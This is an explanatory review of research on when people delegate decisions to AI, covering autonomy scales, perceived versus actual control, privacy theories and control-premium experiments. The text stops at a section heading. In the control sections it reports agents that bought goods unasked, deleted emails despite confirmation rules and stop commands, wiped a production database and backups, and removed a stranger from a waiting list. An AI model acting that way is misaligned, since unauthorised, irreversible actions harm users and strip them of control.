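# Willingness to Let AI Make Decisions: The Roles of Control, Privacy and How the AI Is Presented

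## What it means to let an AI decide

Delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means giving an AI system the authority to make or carry out a decision, rather than asking it for advice. Psychologists, economists, security researchers and interface designers all study what makes people willing to do this, often using different words for the same thing. Much of their research concerns how much control people believe they keep and what happens to their personal information. Some of it looks at how designers present the AI, for instance as a tool or as an expert. The question became practical when companies began to sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue a user's goal by taking actions such as sending messages or making purchases.

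### From advice to action

Suppose someone has to attend a meeting in Lisbon and has connected an AI agent to their email, calendar and payment card. They can ask the agent which flight to take and book it themselves. They can let the agent fill in the booking form and draft an email to their hosts, then press "buy" and "send" themselves. They can let the agent make payments and send messages, but only after they confirm each one. Or they can let the agent run unattended, so that it reads the invitation when it arrives, books the flight, accepts the hosts' offer of dinner and reports the result.

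Asking for a recommendation is not delegation, because the person still chooses and acts. Drafting is a borderline case, because the agent settles small matters such as an email's wording, but nothing takes effect until the person presses "send". When the agent asks for confirmation and then acts, it carries out the person's decision, and when it runs unattended, it makes the decision too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. In practice, authority can be transferred without the other two. A traveller can give an agent authority by storing card details, for example, but the hotel will still bill the traveller for a cancellation.

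Tomašev and colleagues also classify drafting an email as a reversible task and sending one to an outsider as an irreversible one. Letting the AI send the email as well as draft it saves the user one click but removes the last chance to correct a mistake. Agents sometimes take an irreversible step that the user did not choose. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 reported incidents. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, for advice on finding cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card.

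### User roles and levels of autonomy

Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built a scale around the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a decision for developers, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. A program that can only do sums has high autonomy if it runs all night with nobody watching. Each of their five levels takes its name from the user's role, and for the trip to Lisbon the levels would look roughly like this:

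| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests flights or wording; carries out nothing without the user's say-so | Plans the trip and runs the whole process |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the plan and works in parallel, for example on hotels while the user compares flights | Edits the plan and the agent's work; takes over any task at any time |
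| 3. Consultant | Leads the planning and booking; asks about preferences such as budget or location | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over directly |
| 4. Approver | Books alone; stops for missing passwords, obstacles it cannot resolve and consequential actions | Names in advance the actions that need approval; approves or rejects them |
| 5. Observer | Books, pays and replies, and works around obstacles by itself | Reads the activity log; has an emergency off-switch |

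The role names can mislead anyone who compares studies. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, sets this scale beside an earlier one by Morris and colleagues in which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI. An AI consultant on the earlier scale plays a part only when a person invokes it. A user who is a consultant on the scale of Feng and colleagues has already let the agent take the lead. (Whether people delegate more to an AI that a company calls a collaborator is a separate matter, known as role framing.)

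Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade the agent instead, on a scale adapted from the one regulators use for self-driving cars. The principal is the person or body the agent acts for. With no autonomy (A.0), the agent acts only as the principal dictates. With restricted autonomy (A.1), it automates a single task, and with partial autonomy (A.2) a range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take over at any moment. With intermediate autonomy (A.3), it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. With high autonomy (A.4), it handles everything in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. With full autonomy (A.5), it works without oversight or control. Because full autonomy entails the loss of the principal's control, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject it as a goal unless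 the system's reach is contained, its abilities are limited and its alignment is robust.

Intermediate autonomy matters most for the experiments, and its meaning depends on what a designer counts as critical. In *Autonomy Matters*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an agent that spoke for its user in a group chat. In the intermediate condition, it sent messages automatically and asked for confirmation only when it detected sensitive information. An AI travel agent that followed the same rule would ask before mentioning a medical appointment but not before booking a non-refundable hotel.

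### Perceived control and actual control

Perceived control is how much a person believes they can direct, stop or change what an AI does, and actual control is how much their actions do change it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had less control over an agent called OpenClaw than expected. Yue had told the agent to ask for confirmation before it acted on an email inbox, and Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On the real inbox, the agent began deleting messages without asking. According to Wang and colleagues, stop commands sent from a phone had no effect, and more than 200 emails were permanently deleted by the time Yue reached the computer and ended the process. Yue had trusted the agent because of the written instruction and the weeks of successful testing, but neither could block a deletion. Yue also had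 no override, meaning the power to replace or reverse an AI's decision, for the emails already lost.

In such cases, users rely on what Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, calls the "perceived control contract", the boundary that makes a person comfortable letting an agent continue without asking again. People base it on rules that software enforces, written instructions that a model may or may not follow, and the agent's past behavior, which guarantees nothing. Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from public bug reports about coding agents. In three, a control that the person had understood correctly failed. In one of these, an agent twice deleted a branch of code although the tool listed 14 "deny" rules as active. In 17, the control worked as designed, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. In another five, people had treated a written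 instruction as if software enforced it. Yan selected well-documented cases and was the only person to code them, so the counts show how control fails but not how often.

People can also feel they have less control than the settings seem to give them. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reported having little control over their agents, even where the tools let them set boundaries in advance. Given Yan's cases, they may have been right.

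Willingness to use a device may depend on feeling in control rather than on having control. In *Out of Control* (Princi and Krämer, 2020), 209 people tried a wearable posture sensor and read one of three descriptions of how it handled their data. Only one description offered settings for what the device could collect, store and pass on. Intention to use the device did not differ reliably between the groups, but participants who felt more in control of their data intended to use it more. That feeling accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in intention. However, the real sensor lacked these data settings, so the experiment tested only a promise of control. The description with settings also said that data would be stored online and forwarded to third parties, which could have offset the appeal of the settings. And the researchers measured perceived control without varying it, so people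 who liked the device may have felt more in control because they liked it.

### Control before, during and after the act

Before an agent acts, the user can set its goal, its limits and the data it may reach. For example, a user could ask an agent to get them to Lisbon by Monday noon for no more than €400, and let it read their calendar but not their bank statements. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests a formal version of this, in which people write "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for what an agent may spend, send, delete or read. Limits typed into the conversation are weaker because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they arrive through the same channel as every other instruction and have the same standing.

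While the agent works, the user can approve its decisions before it carries them out, or interrupt work already under way. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user continues the task directly. If the traveller presses "stop" when the agent has paid for the flight and is halfway through booking the hotel, someone must already have decided whether the agent finishes the step, abandons it or tries to get the money back. The user also needs time to interrupt. In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

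After an AI has made a decision, a person may override it by replacing or reversing it, and reversing it is harder. The traveller can usually replace a decision by choosing another hotel, but reversing one may be impossible, particularly when it has affected someone else. In another of the incidents, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the stranger's place. Wang and colleagues conclude that reversibility depends on what the agent has permission to do, and that an interface cannot add it later. If they are right, much of the control that people expect to have after an agent acts depends on the permissions it had beforehand.

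Experienced users spread their effort over all three stages. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people set limits in advance, watched agents run and reviewed the results. How closely people checked depended on trust, time pressure and how serious an error would be. Permission can also remain in force after the task that prompted it ends, so users need a way to revoke it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents, found that most of the commercial products but few of the research systems let users change earlier permissions.

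### Two worries about privacy

An agent cannot book a trip without a name, dates and a card number, and it will do better with access to the traveller's whole inbox. This raises worries about what the provider, the company that runs the agent, collects, how long it keeps the data and what it can infer from them. For example, a booking at a hotel next to a cancer clinic could suggest an illness that the traveller never mentioned. Another worry is what the agent tells other people. If asked to explain a late arrival, it might tell the hosts that the traveller has a hospital appointment that morning, which is true and helpful but which the traveller would have kept private.

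Zhang and colleagues distinguish misuse of data by organisations, which people already feared from older systems, from an agent sharing or acting on sensitive information against its user's wishes. Keeping data on the user's own device limits what the provider can learn, while a confirmation box can let the user stop the email to the hosts. Neither remedy addresses the other worry. A study that measures only "privacy concern" may therefore mix two different fears.

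### What the main theories predict

Privacy calculus holds that people weigh the benefits they expect from disclosing information against the risks they perceive. On this account, the traveller connects the inbox if the hours saved seem worth the exposure, and people will give a more useful agent more access even if it is no safer. The results of the posture-sensor experiment fit this account. Princi and Krämer told participants about an insurance programme that would give them the device free in return for their data and might use the data to adjust their rates. They invented the programme but let people sign up as if it were real. A one-point rise in perceived benefits, on a five-point scale, nearly quadrupled the odds of signing up, while a one-point rise in perceived risk cut them by about a quarter. General concern about privacy averaged 4.68 out of 5 but had no detectable effect on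 intention to use the device. Critics of the theory object that people make these trade-offs with incomplete information and too much confidence, so a choice that fits the theory can still rest on a poor estimate of the risk.

According to contextual integrity, a theory from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits its setting. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory's five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is and what rule governs its transmission. The agent may give a passport number to the airline, but giving it to the dinner hosts would be wrong, even though the information, its subject and its sender are the same. The theory therefore predicts that people will object more to particular disclosures than to the total amount an agent knows,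 so a user may accept a provider keeping an archive of their email but stop using the agent because of one sentence it sent to a colleague.

Principal-agent theory, from economics and political science, concerns a principal who hands a task to a delegate they cannot fully observe. A human delegate may have interests of their own. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but a badly specified objective can have a similar effect. For example, an agent told to minimise the fare might book a trip with two changes and a night in an airport. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, reduce the problem to three questions: whether the principal can understand the decision (assessability), whether the principal can still take the task back (dependency), and whether anyone can challenge the result (contestability).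 They predict that good performance encourages reliance, which makes the delegate harder to replace. In a British survey experiment on tax, welfare and bail decisions, descriptions of efficiency gains from AI raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. However, those respondents were judging delegation by the state, whereas a traveller can disconnect an agent they dislike.

Research on willingness to delegate also grew out of the older debate over algorithm aversion, the preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs better. As *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) recounts, Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. In 2019, Logg and colleagues identified conditions under which people prefer algorithmic judgement, which they called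 algorithm appreciation, and Castelo and colleagues found that aversion is stronger for subjective tasks. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) treats both attitudes as dependent on context. The debate was mainly about whose judgement people follow. An agent that pays for a hotel also raises the questions of who acts and whether anyone can still stop it.

### Three measures of willingness

The traveller might tell a pollster that they would never let an AI spend their money, but then hand a decision to one in an experiment where doing so earns them more, and approve every booking the agent proposes during a busy week. Researchers use all three as evidence of willingness to delegate, which is the readiness to hand a decision over.

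Stated intention is what people say they would do. It is cheap to collect, and researchers can ask about agents that do not exist yet, but answering commits the respondent to nothing, and the answer depends on the agent they happen to imagine. Stated intention can still help predict behaviour. In the experiment by Princi and Krämer, intention to use the sensor accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in who signed up, leaving more than half unexplained. The researchers took both measurements in one laboratory session, where people have good reason to act consistently with their stated intentions.

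Observed use records what people do with a working agent on real tasks with real stakes, but their behavior reflects circumstance as well as preference. An employer may require the tool, or users may leave a default setting unchanged. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue, so they are not proof that the user wanted each action. An agent's logs also exclude anyone who declined to install it.

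A consequential choice falls between the two. Researchers give people a decision that affects their money or their data and let them keep it or hand it over. Because the researchers know what each option is worth, they can measure the control premium, which is the expected payoff a person gives up to decide for themselves. This precision requires a narrow task, usually with a known payoff and a clear end, unlike managing an inbox, which has neither.

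## Experiments on what people give up to keep a decision

Suppose an experimenter offers someone $10 for a correct answer. The person has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly alone, and a delegate has a 70 per cent chance of winning the prize for them. Keeping the decision earns the person $6 on average and handing it over earns $7, so someone who knows these odds and still keeps the decision gives up an average of $1. To find that person's full control premium, the experimenter can raise the delegate's odds until the person hands over the decision. If that happens at 75 per cent, the premium is $1.50.

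### Overconfidence and the taste for control

This calculation assumes that the person believes the odds. If they put their own chance at 80 per cent, keeping the decision looks to them like a gain of $1. They overestimate their ability, but they are not paying for control. An experimenter who sees only the choice cannot tell this person from one who knows the odds and wants to decide anyway. Feedback on past performance might lead people to delegate more if they are overconfident, but it gives no reason to delegate to those who value making the decision themselves.

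Researchers who infer people's confidence from their bets can also mistake a preference for control for confidence. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* describes someone who thinks they have a 60 per cent chance of finishing in the top half on a task, yet prefers betting on that to a bet with an objective 70 per cent chance. A researcher who assumed this person cared only about money would conclude that they rated their chance above 70 per cent.

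People can also misjudge which cases they will get wrong. In *Collaboration and delegation between humans and artificial intelligence*, people classified images and could pass some of them to an AI. Effective delegation would have produced better results than every other arrangement, including the AI alone, but people often failed to recognise the hard images, even when they tried to delegate well. The number of images they kept would therefore be a poor measure of how much they wanted control.

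### Bets on oneself, on a partner and on an algorithm

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) dealt with this problem by measuring participants' beliefs before their choices. According to the working paper (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), participants, most of them University of Delaware students, previewed logic questions for 15 seconds each. Some questions came from a quiz they would take later and others from an anonymous partner's quiz. For each question, they estimated the chance that whoever had to answer it would get it right.

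The researchers used a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. A computer picked one question and drew a random percentage. If the participant's estimate was higher than the draw, they won $20 if the answer to that question was correct. Otherwise they got a lottery ticket that paid $20 with the drawn probability. If someone with a true chance of 60 per cent claimed 80 per cent, a draw of 70 would leave them with a 60 per cent chance of winning instead of the lottery's 70 per cent.

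Participants learned about the main task only after this. In each of ten choices, they could stake $20 on their own answer to one question or on their partner's answer to another. Given their stated beliefs, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of decisions if they cared only about money. They did so in 64.9 per cent. If their beliefs had also been accurate, the money-maximising share would have been 50 per cent, so overconfidence explains part of the excess over 50 per cent and a preference for control explains the rest.

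People apparently give up more to keep control when they can't see their own estimates as they choose. In the working paper, participants who saw their estimates on the screen beside each choice bet on themselves 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 56.3 per cent. Another 22 people, who gave no estimates and saw only the questions, bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time.

The average premium was between $0.62 and $1.19, depending on how the researchers estimated it, or 8 to 15 per cent of what participants could expect to earn from the choice. The average participant would accept a chance 3 to 6 percentage points worse to rely on themselves, but would delegate if the gap were ten points, as in the opening example. The most common premium was zero, though more than a quarter of participants had a positive one and a few preferred to depend on their partner. When the two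 chances differed by more than 20 points, almost everyone chose the better one.

Participants knew less about their partner than about themselves, so what looked like a desire for control could have been a dislike of the unknown. To test this, Owens and colleagues gave some participants the partner's own estimate, and gave others that estimate plus the partner's score on an earlier quiz and the question's past success rate. The average individual premium rose. But when the researchers pooled all the choices in the best-informed group, the premium almost vanished, because a few people repeatedly bet on their partner even though their own estimates favored betting on themselves. Dislike of the unknown is therefore unlikely to explain the whole premium, but with fewer than 35 people per group, the study cannot rule out some influence.

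The partner in this experiment took the quiz regardless and made no decisions for the participant. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, came closer to delegation as this report defines it. They asked people at University College London to choose between pairs of shapes. In gain trials, the right shape won £10 and the wrong one won nothing. In loss trials, the right shape lost nothing and the wrong one lost £10. The outcomes were random, so everyone was right half the time, and participants had 120 trials to learn this.

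In another 120 trials, participants could hand the choice to an "artificial advisor", which they knew to be a computer algorithm, after seeing its success rate and fee. In a gain trial, an adviser that was right nine times in ten and charged £2 was worth about £7, compared with £5 for guessing. The researchers set the terms so that delegating was the better financial choice in half the trials, but the 50 participants in the analysis delegated in only 29 per cent. They kept the choice in almost half the trials where delegating was better, but delegated in only 5 per cent of those where keeping it was better.

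Participants put their own accuracy at 57 per cent on average, so they were slightly overconfident. After adjusting for this, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues estimated a control premium of £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. There was no reliable difference between the two, although people might have been expected to hand over choices about losses to avoid later regret.

These premiums are large compared with the £5 that a guess was worth, and they may include more than a taste for control. Participants rated their accuracy only once, at the end, but they saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. Someone who rated their overall accuracy at 57 per cent could still have had a strong hunch about a particular pair. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also conclude that participants knew they were losing money, because the group's average estimate of how well it had delegated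 was close to the truth. But individual estimates correlated only loosely with individual performance (0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains), so some participants knew this much better than others.

### AI delegates and human delegates

A person who refuses to delegate to an algorithm may dislike algorithms or may dislike delegating to anyone. To separate the two, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran two laboratory experiments with money at stake. One involved hiring, which affects other people, and the other forecasting, an analytical task. The experiments also differed in the kind and number of decisions. In both, they measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent.

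Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human agent, even when they knew that the agents performed better. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. If distrust of AI had been the main obstacle, they should have preferred the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that apparent algorithm aversion may owe more to a general preference for making one's own decisions, and that building trust in AI therefore addresses only part of the problem.

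Participants' preference for the AI over the human agent is stronger evidence than their underuse of both. Some of the underuse could be overconfidence, because a participant can accept that an agent beats most people and still expect to beat it. But overconfidence would reduce use of the AI and the human equally, so it could not explain why people favoured the AI.

In three studies, Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, found that people preferred to delegate decisions to AI rather than to humans, especially when a decision could lead to losses. They relate this preference to social risk, the risk of depending on another person, who may be careless or selfish. Showing how a delegate works increased delegation to humans but not to AI. This may be because an explanation reassures people about a human's motives, whereas few people thought the AI had motives.

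The London experiment, in which losses made no difference, is consistent with Candrian and Scherer's finding because it offered only algorithms, while they compared algorithms with people. Both results would follow if the possibility of a loss makes people warier of delegating to a person but doesn't change their view of an algorithm.

Delegating a decision can also change how other people respond. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) used a trust game, in which a lender decides whether to lend and the borrower then decides whether to repay. Lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person. But borrowers were less likely to repay lenders who had delegated, especially to an algorithm, even though the financial incentives were the same. Borrowers explained that the lender seemed to have made little effort. A lender who considered only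 how well the algorithm picked borrowers would therefore overestimate its value.

People's willingness to delegate also depends on what the algorithm is designed to do. Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer studied choices between lotteries, which resemble the choices an automated investment adviser makes for its clients. One algorithm maximised expected value. Given a choice between a sure £8 and an even chance of £20, it would take the gamble, which is worth £10 on average. Most people were happy to delegate to this algorithm from the start. Another algorithm used a participant's earlier choices to pick what that person would have picked, while avoiding clear mistakes. If someone usually took the sure £8, the algorithm would too. Noticeably fewer people delegated to this one.

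An algorithm that imitates its users' preferences offers little that they could not get by choosing for themselves, apart from less effort and fewer slips, so even a small control premium is enough to make people turn it down. The expected-value rule is also easy to understand, whereas users have to trust that an imitating algorithm knows their preferences. Suraci and colleagues ruled out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as a main cause. They did find that a payoff of zero made people more likely to abandon the imitating algorithm, but not the one that maximised expected value.

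AI agents built on language models can learn a user's preferences from written instructions as well as from past choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants decide which kind of information an agent will use to choose lotteries for them. They also guess how many of their own choices each version of the agent will predict correctly. As in the quiz experiment, researchers can then check whether people pick the agent they believe is more accurate or choose for another reason.

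Schaap, a communication researcher at Radboud University, used a conjoint-choice experiment to study how people weigh control against benefits. Participants in this kind of experiment choose between options that differ in several respects at once, which shows how much of one thing they will give up for another. The trade-offs depended on the context, and Schaap concludes that a general aversion to algorithms is too simple an explanation of when people delegate. The Berlin and Zurich results are consistent with this, because people who simply disliked AI would not have preferred it to a human delegate.

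### Responsibility for moral choices

Being responsible for a decision can also be unpleasant. Suppose the person in the opening example would pay $2 to avoid that responsibility. Handing the decision to a delegate with only a 50 per cent chance of success would lose them $1 in expected winnings but still leave them $1 better off overall, so their control premium would be negative. Moral choices are a natural place to look for negative premiums, because a bad outcome falls on someone else and the person who made the choice may feel guilty.

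Surveys and hypothetical dilemmas generally find that people want humans rather than machines to make moral decisions. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested whether this holds when people face such a decision themselves. Across two experiments, 5,639 participants chose between two real charitable donations, a default of $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child and an alternative of $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The choice did not affect participants' own pay, and the researchers carried out one donation in ten.

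Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to another participant, and others could hand it to an AI. The researchers did not explain how either would choose, and people who delegated never learned the outcome. The second experiment used representative samples from Germany and the United States, and the donation was hypothetical for some participants.

| Participants and stakes | Delegated when the delegate was an AI | Delegated when the delegate was a person |
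|---|---|---|
| Mainly Karlsruhe students, real donation | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| German and US samples, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| German and US samples, hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Most people in every group kept the decision, but those who could delegate to an AI did so more often. Asking some of the students to choose which of two donations to destroy, instead of which to make, had no reliable effect. People who found the decision hard were much more likely to delegate it. In the second experiment, 41 per cent of those who called it very difficult delegated, compared with 17 per cent of those who called it very easy.

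Real consequences raised delegation to the AI and lowered delegation to a person. Hüholt and Szech think that people use an AI to avoid responsibility and then persuade themselves that it is good at moral decisions. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. The difference between the groups is small, but it is unlikely to reflect participants' existing opinions because the researchers assigned them to the groups at random.

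The reasons people gave fit this account less well. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, and only 19 per cent mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4 and 44 per cent, although only 27 people did so. Hüholt and Szech can reply that people who wanted to escape the decision would adopt a flattering view of the AI to avoid admitting it. That view had little foundation, because the AI was a neural network that the researchers had trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. It therefore reproduced the judgement of people much like those who delegated to it. But participants did not know this, and some may sincerely have expected a computer to be better at comparing charities.

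Effort could also have played a part. Delegating saved work only when the donation was real, because participants who kept a real decision then had to make it, while those who kept a hypothetical one did not. This could help explain the rise in delegation to the AI, but it cannot explain the fall in delegation to a person, since delegating to a person saved just as much work.

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), studied a choice that did affect participants' own pay. They used a dictator game, in which one person divides $10 with a recipient who has no say. The person dividing the money could involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, but about 35 per cent chose to do it. They gave significantly less.

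Tontrup and Sprigman found that prosocial participants, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve the AI, which suggests that selfishness alone doesn't explain the choice. A control group could use an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps. This let the researchers separate the effect of an apparently responsible agent from the effect of greater distance from the recipient. Participants who assigned more responsibility to ChatGPT were also more likely to use it. The results suggest that some considerate people spent time on a procedure that made it easier to keep the money.

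Delegation may also protect people from the judgement of others. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants decided whether to delegate a logic task and then faced a reward or punishment for that decision. Some could delegate to a person and others to an artificial agent. According to Hüholt and Szech's review of this literature, people who delegate a task that turns out badly are punished less if they delegated it to a machine. But the review also cites an experiment in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a human.

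The way people give instructions can make it easier to avoid responsibility. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study led by the institute that appeared in *Nature*. According to PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported a result themselves, about 75 per cent when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow, and between 12 and 16 per cent when they only had to set the machine a general goal. The pattern was very similar among people who had chosen to delegate. A vague goal lets someone profit from a lie without telling it or asking for it, so giving up detailed control may be part of what makes delegation attractive to some users.

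### From small stakes to daily life

The stakes in these experiments were smaller than the prizes suggest. In the London experiment, participants received the average outcome of ten trials drawn at random from 120. Giving up £2.50 on one trial reduced a person's expected pay by about two pence, and all the mistakes in a session together reduced it by about 70 pence. In the Delaware quiz, each choice had a one in thirty chance of determining someone's pay, so a premium of about a dollar reduced expected pay by three or four cents. Economists pay for randomly selected choices in the hope that people will treat each one as if it counted, but even if participants did, keeping control cost them very little.

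The experiments also don't show how the premium grows with the stakes, because the prizes stayed fixed at $20 and £10. If people give up 8 to 15 per cent of the value at any scale, a traveller deciding whether to let an agent spend €400 on a trip to Lisbon would forgo €32 to €60 to do the booking themselves. If the premium is always about a dollar, it would hardly affect the decision. The quiz participants kept control when it cost little and gave it up when it cost a lot, which suggests that the percentage would shrink as the sums grew, but these studies tested only small sums.

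Other features of the laboratory experiments probably make people look more willing to delegate than they are. The experimenters often displayed the odds, and the quiz participants bet on themselves more when they did not see them. Hardly anyone knows the success rate of an agent that manages email. The possible harm is also limited in the laboratory, where a user whose delegate fails only misses out on a prize. An agent with a payment card and an inbox can do far more harm. Someone who declines to use it may be sensibly cautious, so it would be a mistake to count their refusal as a control premium.

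Convenience, by contrast, can make people more willing to delegate. Choosing between two shapes takes a few seconds, so participants saved almost no time by delegating, while an agent that books a whole trip may save its user an evening. People may therefore hand over tasks at home that they would have kept in an experiment, even if they feel the same about control. This is one reason everyday behaviour is a poor guide to the premium. People often keep decisions because they know their own needs best, or give them up because they are busy. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, use an experiment to remove such practical benefits and find that some people will pay to avoid choosing.

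People who use an agent every day delegate repeatedly. In the lottery experiments, participants mostly stuck to their first decision about whether to delegate across rounds. But delegating may change what people want from the decision. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, from the German research centre RC Trust, describes a study of cooperation in which handing the choice to an agent seemed to alter participants' preferences or the way they would act. This was true even though participants had written the rules, set the goals or chosen the training data for their agents, and so had given up less control than people who hand a decision to a stranger's algorithm.

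Most of the other experiments offered an all-or-nothing choice, but people who use an agent can often keep some influence over what it does. This difference may matter a great deal. *Don't patronize me!* attributes much of the reluctance to delegate to a preference for authorship, the wish to have contributed to the result. It cites a 2016 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people were unwilling to use a much better algorithm unless they could influence its prediction slightly.

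## Experiments that vary how much control the user keeps

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be less averse to an algorithm if they could correct its mistakes. The paper appeared in print in *Management Science* in 2018, and later studies of adjustable algorithms build on its design.

### Adjusting a forecast

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high-school students ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model could make the same predictions, and participants knew that it missed by 17.5 percentile points on average. They earned $5 if their own forecasts missed by no more than five points on average, and a dollar less for each additional five points. Most participants had to decide at the start whether to rely on the model or on themselves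 for all 20 forecasts.

Only 32 per cent of people chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, and 73 per cent when they could replace ten of the 20 forecasts. People who could make changes also had smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model.

Another group did not have to choose. They saw every forecast the model made and could change it as much as they liked. On average they moved the forecasts by 8.2 points, compared with 4.7 points for people who had chosen the model with a ten-point limit. They still stayed much closer to the model than people who made their forecasts without seeing the model's, who differed from it by 18.7 points.

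The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much people could change the model's forecasts. When they could not change them at all, 47 per cent chose to use the model. That share rose to 71 per cent when they could move the forecasts by up to ten points, and was 71 per cent with a limit of five points and 68 per cent with a limit of two. Lowering the limit from ten points to two made no detectable difference. Even with the two-point limit, people moved the forecasts by only 1.3 points on average.

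A two-point change can reduce a 17.5-point error only slightly. The bonus in this experiment started at 50 cents and fell by ten cents for every five points of error, so someone who moved every forecast two points in the right direction would have gained about four cents. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over a forecast but care little about how much they have. Their percentages can't be used to calculate a control premium, because nobody had to give anything up for the right to make changes.

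### Replications, and an explanation in place of control

The original researchers repeated the result with a different forecasting task, and an independent group, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), has since reproduced it in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They preregistered their study, publishing their plan before collecting data. Participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour from the weather, the time and the type of day. The model's forecasts were off by 80 bicycles on average, a large error given mean demand of 190. Of the participants who could not change its forecasts, 51.1 per cent chose to use the model, compared with 73.9 per cent of those who could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles. This comparison covers 180 of the 280 participants, because the others could change the forecasts freely and so had no choice to make.

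The gain of 23 percentage points matches the one in the earlier online experiment but is only about half the gain in the laboratory. Most of this variation comes from the people who could not adjust the model. Between 32 and 51 per cent of them accepted it, depending on the experiment, whereas between 68 and 76 per cent of people accepted a model they could adjust.

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people want control only because they cannot see how an algorithm works. They showed about half of the participants graphs of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, affected the model's prediction. If an explanation could replace control, these graphs should have made people more willing to accept a model they could not change. Use of the model rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. A study of this size could easily miss a modest effect, so the result suggests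 that explanations increase use less than control does, but it does not settle whether they increase it at all.

Some participants could spot where the model went wrong, so their changes were not always mistakes. In the bicycle experiment, most people made less accurate predictions than the model, but 68 did better, and 67 of them had seen its predictions.

People can also have control earlier, when they choose and set up the algorithm. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites evidence that forecasters who are allowed to do this are more satisfied and make fewer changes to the resulting forecasts. They are often good at avoiding the worst models, though they do not always pick the best one. The paper also cites a 2020 review by Burton and colleagues that lists a lack of perceived control among five main causes of algorithm aversion.

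The effect of adjustability is therefore well supported for forecasts that people could otherwise make themselves. These experiments do not show what happens when someone else reacts to a decision.

### Overriding a pricing algorithm

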